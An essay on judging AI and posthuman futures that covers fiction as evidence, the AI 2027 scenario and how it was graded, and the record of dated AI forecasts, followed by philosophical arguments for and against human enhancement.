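When Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to introduce people to the subject of advanced AI, more than half of them brought up the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They offered these stories as a starting point for discussion, not as fact, but *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) argues that even this is a mistake. According to LessWrong's *Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he first named the fallacy in a 2003 talk.

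One problem with treating stories as forecasts is that writers choose plots for drama, and a computer that rebels is more dramatic than one that works perfectly. Evidence for a claim has to be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Novels about rebellious machines fail this test because writers would have produced them either way, so a thousand such novels are no better evidence than one. If a novelist knows something about computers, that knowledge may be good evidence, but it would be just as good without the plot.

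Stories also anchor people's estimates. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African. The median answer was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. A film can have the same effect. Someone who says that the future won't be exactly like *Terminator* has still started with an army of robots and adjusted from there, perhaps by imagining a smaller army. They may never consider a machine like Lem's Golem, which loses interest in people and stops talking.

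The third problem is detail. A novelist has to decide whether a gun fires or jams, and can't write that it fires with a probability of 60%. Each such decision makes the story more vivid but less probable, since a sequence of events can't be more likely than any one event in it. Yet people, even professionals, often judge a more detailed story to be more likely. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of analysts how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second group gave a higher probability, about 0.5% compared with 0.1%, although every future that fits the second description also fits the first. The invasion provided a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

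The plot of *Colossus* shows how quickly the probabilities shrink. Suppose each step below has a 70% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Chance that the story has got this far |
|---|---|
| The United States gives a computer sole control of its missiles | 70% |
| The Soviet Union builds a similar computer | 49% |
| The two computers discover each other and demand a link | 34% |
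| Both governments give in | 24% |
| The combined machine defeats every attempt to disconnect it | 17% |

If a story has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole story has about a 17% chance of coming true. A real novel has hundreds of steps, so at similar odds its chance is much lower.

This arithmetic is easy to abuse. The 17% applies to only one route, and if there were three other, mutually exclusive routes to a computer ending up in charge, each with a 10% chance, the total would be 47%. People who want an outcome to look unlikely can also split one route into as many steps as they need. In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's route to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at 2%. Trump won the nomination, and Yudkowsky later used the case to illustrate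 what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. A candidate who survives three stages has shown that he is stronger than expected, so his chances at the fourth should go up, but people seldom raise them enough.

### What stories are good for

Stories are still useful for testing claims about what is possible. If somebody claims that a machine that always follows its instructions can't do any harm, Williamson's "With Folded Hands" is a fair reply. Even an improbable counterexample is enough to put that claim in doubt, as long as it is coherent. But a skilled writer can hide a gap in the logic that an engineer would notice, so readers still have to check whether the story holds together.

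A story can also test a plan. Armies play war games because a general responding to an imagined invasion may find out that two units are counting on the same bridge. The discovery is useful even if nobody invades. The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, uses a similar exercise for AI. Eight to fourteen people spend four hours playing governments, companies and others in a world where an American company has just built a superhuman AI programmer and China has stolen it. Its *About Us* page describes more than 30 versions of the game. Most end in superintelligence, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war.

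We can't treat the outcomes of these games as probabilities. The organisers choose the starting point and the players have four hours, so a few wars in 30 games are very weak evidence about the risk of a real one. But a congressional staff member who has played may notice that no one in the government had the authority to do what the game required.

### AI 2027

The scenario behind the game is AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, an unusual mixture of story and forecast that appeared in April 2025 and is probably the most discussed AI forecast of recent years. The group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who had published a similar scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021. More than a year before ChatGPT, it anticipated models that reason step by step, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. But the export controls came about two years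 earlier than Kokotajlo had expected, and a predicted rise in AI propaganda failed to appear, as the blogger Scott Alexander recalled in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025).

To write *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his colleagues extended trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They wrote one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. After writing a bleak ending, in which the AI kills nearly everyone, they wrote a more hopeful one that branches off from roughly the same premises.

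The plot follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that focuses on AI that can speed up AI research. In 2025 its agents are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026 they make its algorithmic progress 50% faster. In mid-2026 China's government begins to bring the country's leading AI researchers together in a single collective. Late that year, the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. Over 2027 the AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks.

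Yudkowsky's complaints about stories apply to much of "AI 2027". The text is deliberately vivid, since Alexander rewrote the others' material to make it engaging, and the probability that events would follow the whole plot was always close to zero. The group tried to offset this by publishing its research and probabilities alongside the story, but readers still misunderstood the title. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, but put most of the probability on later years. Kokotajlo thought there was a 50% chance of it arriving by 2028, while his colleague Eli Lifland gave the same chance by 2031. Alexander suggested that people read the scenario as a fast one, at about the 80th percentile for speed.

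The scenario is full of dates and numbers that can be checked, and its authors have checked it twice. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, with most of the qualitative predictions on schedule.

| What *AI 2027* predicted | What happened |
|---|---|
| The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, reaches 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
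| The leading company's sales reach $18 billion a year in 2025 | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| That company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October |
| The leader is 3 to 9 months ahead of its American rivals | A lead of 0 to 2 months |

In August 2026 the group raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* judged the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", to be very accurate. The section on China was less accurate, since there was no sign that Beijing had merged its AI projects. AI's estimated boost to software research was also well behind schedule, partly because the group now thought the boost had started out smaller than it believed in 2025.

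The authors graded their own predictions, though they published the figures and some of the grades are low. Using a single "pace" also has a weakness, because it assumes that events are following the scenario at a different speed, and a failed prediction about China's government isn't a matter of speed. The group says it looks for signs that events are departing from the scenario entirely, but a figure such as 75% can't record them.

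The group's own forecasts have moved considerably in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows that between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035. Newspapers reported this as a retreat. Then coding agents improved faster than the group had expected. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using it, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows that by August he had moved it again, to November 2027. Lifland's median was January 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that the milestone would come after October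 2070.

The largest change came in November 2026, after METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had spent 11 weeks studying the AI company Anthropic from the inside. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast at the end of 2026, but software accounts for only about half of progress and more computing power for the rest, so overall progress would be about 1.45 times as fast.

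All the forecasters in the group now expect that, in 2027, an AI will be able to replace a leading company's whole human research staff, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November was less than 4%. They think the model was wrong, though something improbable may have happened instead.

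A forecast that changes this much because of one report is only as reliable as that report. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the tests are analysed. It falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. The tests also favour tasks with clear answers, on which current systems do best.

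### The record of dated forecasts

Few earlier futurists made this many checkable predictions, but several gave dates. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and another would prove an important new theorem. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. I. J. Good was slightly more careful that year, calling it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

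In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec estimated how much computing it would take to do the job of the retina, scaled this up to the whole brain, and got about 10 trillion calculations a second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Ray Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that by 2029 a machine will pass the Turing test, which requires convincing judges in conversation that it is human.

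| Forecast | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell (1958): a computer is world chess champion | 1968 | 29 years late: Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Simon (1965): machines can do any human work | 1985 | Wrong |
| Good (1965): an ultraintelligent machine, more probable than not | 2000 | Did not happen |
| Moravec (1988): a supercomputer matches the brain's computing power | 2010 | Early, on his estimate of the brain |
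| Moravec (1988): a $1,000 computer does so | 2030 | Early, on the same estimate |
| Vinge (1993): greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Undecided |
| Kurzweil (1999): a machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | Passed in short versions; his formal bet is undecided |
| Kurzweil (2005): the singularity | 2045 | Undecided |

Moravec did best because he extended a trend that was already smooth and easy to measure. The fastest supercomputer passed 10 trillion calculations a second in the early 2000s, and by 2017 a graphics card costing less than $1,000 could do the same. The comparison with a brain remains uncertain. Moravec later multiplied his estimate of the brain's computing power by ten, and a 2020 review by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith found serious estimates up to 10,000 times higher than the original. The hardware also arrived long before anyone knew what program to run on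 it, so Moravec's hardware date was a poor guide to when human-level minds would arrive.

Kurzweil's general record is worse than his reputation. Volunteers organised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong graded 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019, and rated about half of them plainly false and roughly a quarter true or mostly true. But many of these were about consumer gadgets, such as virtual-reality contact lenses, and a forecaster who is wrong about those can still be right about AI. In a 2025 study by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges held five-minute conversations with both a person and a language model told to play a human character, and picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor sets a stricter test, in which three judges must each interview the machine for two hours.

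As of December 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but no publicly known system is superintelligent. Simon and Good were therefore wrong about the date. Vinge's forecast runs until 2030, but it may be hard to settle even then, because it is unclear whether a machine would count as having "greater-than-human intelligence" if it were far better than people at proving theorems but worse at other things.

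Simon and Good expected AI too soon, but more recent forecasts have erred in both directions. In the 2025 survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, and it reached 81%. But they predicted only about half of the AI companies' actual revenue. In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics chosen in 2000. A proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was found with AI in November 2026, about a year after the forecast appeared.

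### The route that was supposed to be easier

Vinge also thought that amplifying human intelligence would probably be easier than building pure AI. So far he has been wrong, at least about amplification that changes the brain.

The best brain-computer interfaces turn signals from electrodes in or on the brain into cursor movements or speech. In a 2024 study at the University of California, Davis, a man who had almost lost his speech to motor neurone disease used 256 implanted electrodes to talk through a computer. It got about 97% of his words right from a vocabulary of 125,000, at about 32 words a minute. This was a transformation for him, but people usually talk at about 150 words a minute, so the device restored part of a normal ability rather than extending it. Elon Musk's company Neuralink, which has often described enhancement as its long-term aim, reported in January 2026 that 21 people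 with severe paralysis or similar conditions had joined its trials. They used the implants mainly to control computers.

A 2018 experiment at Wake Forest and the University of Southern California came closer to enhancement. Researchers recorded activity in the hippocampus, a region that helps to form memories, and played back patterns from it while people tried to remember pictures. Scores rose by about 35%. But the participants were a few epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, and some had poor memories to start with. Nobody has shown that an implant makes a healthy person more intelligent than other healthy people.

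Biological routes to superhuman intelligence are no further along. A 2019 analysis estimated that choosing the embryo with the highest genetic score for intelligence out of ten would add about 2.5 IQ points on average. The children would also need twenty years to grow up. Uploading would require emulating a human brain, which nobody has done.

Futurists have also set dates for life extension. FM-2030 expected people to be ageless by around 2030, but he died of cancer in 2000, aged 69, and his body is in cryonic storage in Arizona. Kurzweil has predicted that by about 2030 the most diligent people will reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year of life expectancy for every year that passes. That would reverse the recent trend. A 2024 study led by the epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky found that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990 in the countries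 with the longest-lived populations. The oldest person whose age has been confirmed is still Jeanne Calment, who died in France in 1997 at 122.

Laboratory research on aging is making progress. The drug rapamycin lengthens the lives of mice even when they start taking it in late middle age. In January 2026 the American company Life Biosciences got permission for the first human trial of partial reprogramming, which tries to return old cells to a younger state. The trial mainly tests whether the treatment is safe in people with damaged optic nerves. No drug has yet been shown to extend the human lifespan, and proving that one does could take decades because trial participants would have to grow old.

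That delay probably explains much of the difference between the routes. Engineers can change an AI model, test it the same afternoon, and copy the versions that work. A surgeon who wants to improve a brain needs a volunteer, approval from an ethics committee and several years, and can't restore the brain from a saved copy if the operation fails. Vinge was right that evolution had solved the hardest problems, but researchers still have to work out how those solutions work.

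He could still claim a partial success. His idea of amplification included people working closely with computers, without surgery, and a mathematician with a 2026 AI model can do things that neither she nor any colleague could do in 1993. But this amplification depends on progress in AI, the supposedly harder route, which came first and then made the easier one possible.

### What forecasters expect now

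The most systematic evidence on expert opinion comes from the panel that was asked about the Millennium Prize Problems. It includes AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and "superforecasters", who are generalists with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of that year. The survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and defined it unusually exactly. A system on sale to the public must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the person.

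The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert put it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. News reports tend to quote 2050 without this condition. If one treats the medians as one person's views, the overall chance of AGI passes 50% only in the late 2050s, because that person also allows a 20% chance that it won't come this century.

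The same survey gives reasons to suspect that these dates are too late. Over nine months, experts and superforecasters had both raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040. The median expert also expected AI to manage software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but not eight-hour tasks until 2030. METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open. However, METR's tasks come from software, where progress has been fastest, while the panel's definition of AGI covers every desk job.

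The AI Futures Project's forecast is more than twenty years earlier than the panel's, and for a more demanding standard than the panel's AGI. In November its members put the chance at between 35% and 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work, and better than top experts at virtually every task, will exist before 2028. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the Anthropic study, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The panel answered before METR published that study, so some members may have changed their minds since. But much of the disagreement is about whether faster AI research will lead to further acceleration or run into bottlenecks, which a survey can't settle.

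People who work in AI also expect more from it than the public does. In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to its own staff and to American adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded, and 39% of the public, expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, and 5% of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. A Korean summary of the research, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, and reports that the two groups largely agreed about what AI can already do.

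Both groups also reasoned alike about the consequences. In each, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So they disagree mostly about how fast the technology will improve. The staff have better information on this, because they use models before the public does and see what AI does to their own work. They also have reasons to be biased, since people who doubt that AI will matter rarely apply to Anthropic, and those who work there may profit if investors share their expectations. Their forecast about discoveries already looks better than the public's, because the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came three months after the survey and would surely count as Nobel-level work if mathematics had a Nobel Prize. Their forecast about jobs is harder to judge, because most people's work is less like mathematics than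 an AI researcher's is.

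## Would it be good to become posthuman?

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether anyone should want to become posthuman. Bostrom made the most careful case for it in his 2008 essay, where he defined posthumans by their far greater healthspan, cognition or emotional capacity. His critics range from secular liberals to the Vatican, and several object to claims he didn't make.

### Bostrom's two claims

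Bostrom claimed that some possible posthuman lives would be very good, though he accepted that others would be wretched, as some human lives are. He also claimed that it could be very good for most people alive today to become posthuman in some way.

Even if a posthuman life would be better than a human one, it might not be good for a human to become posthuman. Suppose the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs, even by Bloggs's own standards. Turning into Haydn still might not be good for Bloggs, because he would lose his memories and character and perhaps wouldn't survive the change. Whether a person would survive enhancement is a separate question. Bloggs might also have commitments he could no longer keep. Bostrom accepted that becoming posthuman could be bad for a man devoted to a wife who deeply opposes it, but thought that few people are in that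 position.

He sorted objections to posthumanity into five levels:

| Level | Objection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It can't be done | No technology will ever produce a posthuman |
| 1 | It is too difficult or costly | The treatments have dangerous side effects |
| 2 | It would be bad for society | Posthumans and humans come into conflict |
| 3 | Posthuman lives would be worse than human lives | A life without human limits is shallow |
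| 4 | We couldn't benefit | The life is good for posthumans but not for people who turn into them |

Bostrom's essay addresses only levels 3 and 4. He set aside feasibility, cost, risk and social effects, though he agreed that they matter in deciding what to do. He also assumed that posthumans would live in a society that suits them roughly as well as ours suits us. Someone could therefore accept both his claims and still vote to ban enhancement because they think it is too dangerous.

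Bostrom's main argument starts from what people already value. They buy cars with air bags and demand higher pay for dangerous work. Economists have used choices like these to estimate that prime-aged American workers value their own lives at about $7 million. People are less consistent in what they say about long life. In one American poll, only 27% wanted to live to 100 or beyond, but 64% of the same people said that reaching 100 would be worth a lifetime of careful eating, regular exercise and no alcohol. Bostrom suspected that they treated the first question as a game and the second as a real choice, although the second may also have made them picture a healthier old age.

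He gave more weight to the views of people who know what being old is like. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not give up any of their remaining time for excellent health, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. If most healthy 90-year-olds want another healthy year, that is evidence against the idea that 90 years is enough, and the same reasoning applies at any later age.

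Cognition is similar. Societies spend heavily on education, and gifted musicians seem at least as eager to improve as people with little talent. Greater ability therefore appears to stay worthwhile up to the top of the human range, and it would be odd if it stopped being worthwhile just beyond that. Bostrom admitted that his evidence here was anecdotal, and that gifted musicians may have become good because they cared more about music to begin with.

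Emotional enhancement is harder to define. People do try to overcome irrational fears and become more patient, so they evidently think some emotional traits are better than others. Bostrom suggested that there may also be valuable emotions that no human brain can produce. A young child can't understand why adults make such a fuss about romantic love, and we may be just as unable to understand the value of those emotions.

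A separate argument appeals to our ignorance of what posthuman lives could be like. Someone with posthuman capacities could live in many ways that we can't, so there are far more possible posthuman lives than human ones. Bostrom compared us to a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. If a traveller reports plains, forests and a sea beyond the ridge, the tribe should expect to find something valuable there. The comparison supports the claim that *some* posthuman lives would be very good. But others could be worse than ours, including lives with longer or more intense suffering than any human could endure, and the range of possibilities doesn't show which changes would lead to the good ones.

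Bostrom called his argument defeasible, meaning that further evidence or reasoning could overturn it. People can want something that isn't good for them, and even the best available judges may be wrong. A critic could, for example, identify a mistake that very old people make when they ask for another year.

### The reversal test

Many people think that making everyone more intelligent would do more harm than good. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, argued that some of this opposition comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. In one experiment they cited, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those who already had reliable power, 60% chose to keep it and 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that group, 58% chose to keep their service and 6% chose the more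 reliable one.

To see how the test works, suppose that a safe and cheap treatment would raise everyone's intelligence slightly. A critic opposes it because clever people are more easily bored and invent deadlier weapons. If those reasons are decisive, a slightly *less* intelligent population should be happier and safer, so she ought to welcome a treatment that makes everyone a little duller. Almost nobody does. If she rejects that treatment too, she believes that today's level of intelligence is better than the levels just above and just below it. In symbols, let G(x) be how good the overall consequences are when average intelligence is x, let x₀ be today's level, and let d be a small change. She believes that

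G(x₀ + d) < G(x₀) and G(x₀ − d) < G(x₀)

so that x₀ is a peak on the curve. Most points on a curve are on a slope, and it would be a coincidence if humanity happened to be standing on a peak. The critic may be right, but she owes an explanation.

Bostrom and Ord considered four explanations that she might give:

- **Evolution has already found the best level.** This is plausible for the size of the heart. But large brains used to be costly because food was scarce and babies' heads had to fit through the birth canal, and both problems have eased. Evolution also selects for reproduction, which isn't the same as a good life.
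- **The change itself would be too disruptive.** The United States may be right to keep its old units of measurement even though metric ones are better. But schools could adapt to cleverer children, and the cost of doing so would come once while the benefits would last.
- **The consequences are too uncertain.** They could also be better than anyone expects. A tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as clever as modern humans couldn't have foreseen poetry. Greater intelligence might also help people avert other dangers, such as pandemics.
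- **We have no duty to create people with better lives.** Even so, people already alive could benefit from becoming cleverer, just as they would suffer from eating lead paint.

They added a double reversal test for critics who remain unconvinced. In this scenario, a poison in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage, and a permanent gene therapy would raise intelligence just enough to cancel it out. Most people would take the therapy. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and everyone will become cleverer than before unless somebody intervenes. Adding more poison to prevent this would be absurd. But leaving the water alone has the same result as giving people the therapy without any poisoning, so anyone who would leave it alone has little reason to fear the consequences of enhancement.

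The test doesn't favour every change. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and people would have to replace their clothes and doorways. The test is also weaker for large changes, as Bostrom and Ord conceded in a footnote, because a long stretch of the curve is more likely to contain a peak than a short one. A posthuman capacity is by definition a very large change, so the test supports a modest rise in intelligence much better than it supports becoming posthuman. A society could reapply the test after each small rise, but it would have to check every time that things were still getting better.

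### Repugnance and human nature

Leon Kass, an American physician and bioethicist who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, thought that feelings can be a better guide than arguments. In a 1997 essay against human cloning, "The Wisdom of Repugnance", he pointed out that most people can't fully explain what is wrong with incest between consenting adults, but they don't conclude that nothing is wrong with it. Repugnance may likewise be a sign that a technology violates something important, even before anyone can put it into words.

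Kass admitted that revulsion isn't an argument and that people now calmly accept things that once disgusted them. He therefore has no way to tell whether a particular revulsion reflects wisdom or just unfamiliarity. He himself argued against in vitro fertilisation in the early 1970s. Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* that critics in that decade wrongly predicted that children would suffer severe psychological damage on learning they came from a test tube. Repugnance is a good reason to look for an argument against a practice, though people don't always find one.

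Kass also argued that human nature is a special gift that deserves respect. In his view, turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanise him, and trying to turn him into more than a man might too. Bostrom replied that nature also gives people cancer, dementia and a capacity for cruelty, so being natural doesn't make something good. He proposed judging changes by humane values and personal aspirations.

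Emotional enhancement is still difficult to evaluate, because a technology that changes what people value also changes how they judge the result. Someone whose brain has been altered to love her new condition will call it wonderful whatever it is like. We can trust a 90-year-old who says she wants another year partly because no one has engineered her to enjoy being 90.

### *Brave New World* as an argument

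Kass told readers who doubted him to read Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. In Huxley's World State, technicians grow babies in bottles and adapt them to fixed castes, and adults take a pleasant drug called soma whenever they feel unhappy. Kass wrote in 2002 that mastering human nature would inevitably lead to this kind of degradation, and that man would become "a contented cow" in his moment of triumph.

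But Huxley's characters aren't posthuman. Bostrom observed that their lifespans are ordinary and that their intellectual and emotional lives are poorer than ours, because the state uses technology to stunt most of them before birth and discourages nearly all of them from thinking independently. He argued that the best protection against such a state is to let adults decide how to alter themselves and parents decide which reproductive technologies to use, so that no world controller can decide for everyone.

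In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, Mustapha Mond, one of the ten dictators known as World Controllers, argues against making everyone clever. He describes an experiment in which the authorities settled Cyprus with 22,000 Alphas, members of the most intelligent caste. None of them wanted to do the menial work, and within six years they had fought a civil war that killed 19,000 of them. The experiment is fictional, and Mond has an obvious interest in believing what he says it shows.

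Soma gives bioconservatives a better argument. The citizens of *Brave New World* take it gladly, so a contented population can still be living badly. The freedoms Bostrom defends would stop a dictator, but they wouldn't stop millions of free people from buying contentment, or competitive parents from all choosing the same traits. Soma isn't an enhancement by his definition, because emotional capacity includes responding fittingly to events, but a company could still sell it. Bostrom would address that danger through education, persuasion and social reform, which may or may not be enough. However, this is a danger in the process of becoming posthuman, and it doesn't show that every posthuman life would be bad.

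### Equal rights and an enhanced elite

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama worried that human enhancement would undermine equality. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argued that liberal democracy depends on a belief that beneath differences of race, wealth and talent, everyone shares some human essence, which he called Factor X. Slave owners denied that the people they enslaved shared it fully. If engineers changed that essence in only some people, those people might claim greater rights, and it would be hard to explain why they were wrong.

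Bostrom answered that Western societies extended full moral status to women, to men without property and to people of other races without taking it away from anyone else, and that they could extend it to posthumans too. But Fukuyama could reply that he feared a new class would claim *higher* status. The philosopher Allen Buchanan answers that fear more directly. If equal rights depend on reaching a threshold, such as being able to reason about how to live, then going far beyond it doesn't give anyone more rights, just as a Nobel laureate has no more human rights than a bus driver. This shows that equality could be justified in a society of humans and posthumans, but not that the powerful would respect it.

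Some critics expect violence between posthumans and ordinary people. The lawyers George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi called for the world to treat inheritable genetic modification as a crime against humanity, because posthumans might enslave ordinary people or ordinary people might attack them first. Bostrom replied that there would probably be a continuum of differently enhanced people rather than two separate species. He added that the tallest 90% of the population could already join forces and kill the shortest 10%, and that laws and institutions help prevent this. Height is a poor comparison, though, because it gives people little advantage in planning a coup. Bostrom conceded that a single being powerful enough to take over the planet would be a different matter, and that anyone creating one would have to make sure it was humane.

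A more likely problem is that rich parents buy enhancements for their children, who earn more as a result and buy still better ones for their own children. An advantage that once came from money would then be inherited biologically.

Bostrom and Ord applied their test to this case. If making the rich cleverer would be bad because it increases inequality, they asked, would the world be better if the rich suffered slight brain damage? They also asked whether it would have been better for nobody to learn to read while only elites had access to education. Both questions suggest that an unequal benefit can be worth having, particularly if governments later make it cheap for everyone, as many did with schooling. But literacy, unlike some enhancements, can't be passed on through genes, and people with a runaway advantage could gain the power to stop others from catching up. This objection is at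 Bostrom's level 2, so it doesn't refute either of his claims, but it may be the best reason to regulate enhancement.

### Children whose parents chose their genes

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to parents selecting or editing their children's genes, which is one way of making posthumans. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), he argued that people each need to see themselves as the author of their own life. An adolescent can argue with her upbringing and reject much of it, but she can't do the same with a decision her parents made about her genes before she was born, and she can never make such a decision about theirs. Habermas accepted interventions to prevent serious disease, because he thought parents could safely assume that the child would have agreed.

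Bostrom replied that a child with chosen genes has as much choice as one whose genes came from chance, and perhaps more, since good health and a good memory open up more careers than they close. He also argued that if playing Mozart to pregnant women made their children better musicians, nobody would ban it for fear that a violinist might one day feel "programmed".

Part of Habermas's objection still stands, because he cared more about the relationship between parent and child than about how many careers the child could choose from. The objection is strongest when parents choose a narrow trait, such as a champion swimmer's build, to suit their own plan, and weakest when they choose a trait that is useful in almost any life. It doesn't apply to adults who decide to enhance themselves.

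The American philosopher Michael Sandel objects to the attitude behind enhancement. In "The Case Against Perfection" (2004), he argued that parents should be "open to the unbidden", ready to love a child they didn't design. The wish to control everything makes that harder and could also weaken solidarity. People who know that their talents are partly luck have a reason to share with the less lucky. Healthy people pay into the same insurance as sick ones because nobody knows who will fall ill. Once parents can choose their children's traits, others may treat a child's disability as the parents' fault.

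Bostrom answered that his essay was about whether a posthuman life could be good, not about what the desire for one reveals about a person's character. Bostrom and Ord also acknowledged that Sandel may pass the reversal test, because he seems to think parents already have too much control over their children. Sandel's idea that life is a gift is harder to defend. He held that even people without religious beliefs can see life this way. But a lottery prize is also unearned, and no one thinks the winner should leave it untouched. A duty to respect a gift is easier to understand if someone gave it.

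### What the Vatican teaches

Catholic teaching holds that human life is a gift from God. In 2025 and 2026 the Vatican published several documents on technology and human nature, two of which discuss transhumanism directly. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a long statement on AI from two Vatican departments, one responsible for doctrine and the other for culture and education, discusses it in a footnote. It supports scientific progress but objects that transhumanists and posthumanists treat the body "more as an obstacle than as an integral part" of a person. In the Catholic view, a human being is a unity of body and soul, and the body shares in human dignity.

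The charge fits people who hope to leave their bodies behind by uploading. It fits Bostrom's case for a longer healthspan less well, since someone who wants to keep her body healthy for 170 years evidently values it.

The International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican, examined the subject at much greater length in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026). It described the transhumanist search for immortality through technology as naive and arrogant. It used "posthumanism" mainly for the view that there is no distinct human form worth preserving, and called that view a kind of escapism. This use of the term is closer to Hayles's subject than to Bostrom's.

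Its main argument is that every human being begins as a child. People find that they already exist, in a body they did not choose and usually among people who care for them, and they have to work out who they are from there. Someone who regards the body as raw material has forgotten this. The theologians warned against resignation to every limitation as well as against blind faith in technology. But they would rather help families raise children than plan a being who has outgrown childhood. They concluded that humanity needs a "saving relationship" with God, not an evolutionary leap.

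Bostrom noted that many religious people already expect a radical transformation after death and think it will be very good for them. The commission agrees that humanity has a destiny beyond its present condition, but holds that people can only receive it from God. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who may transform us and how. A reader who doesn't believe in God has little reason to accept the Catholic answer.

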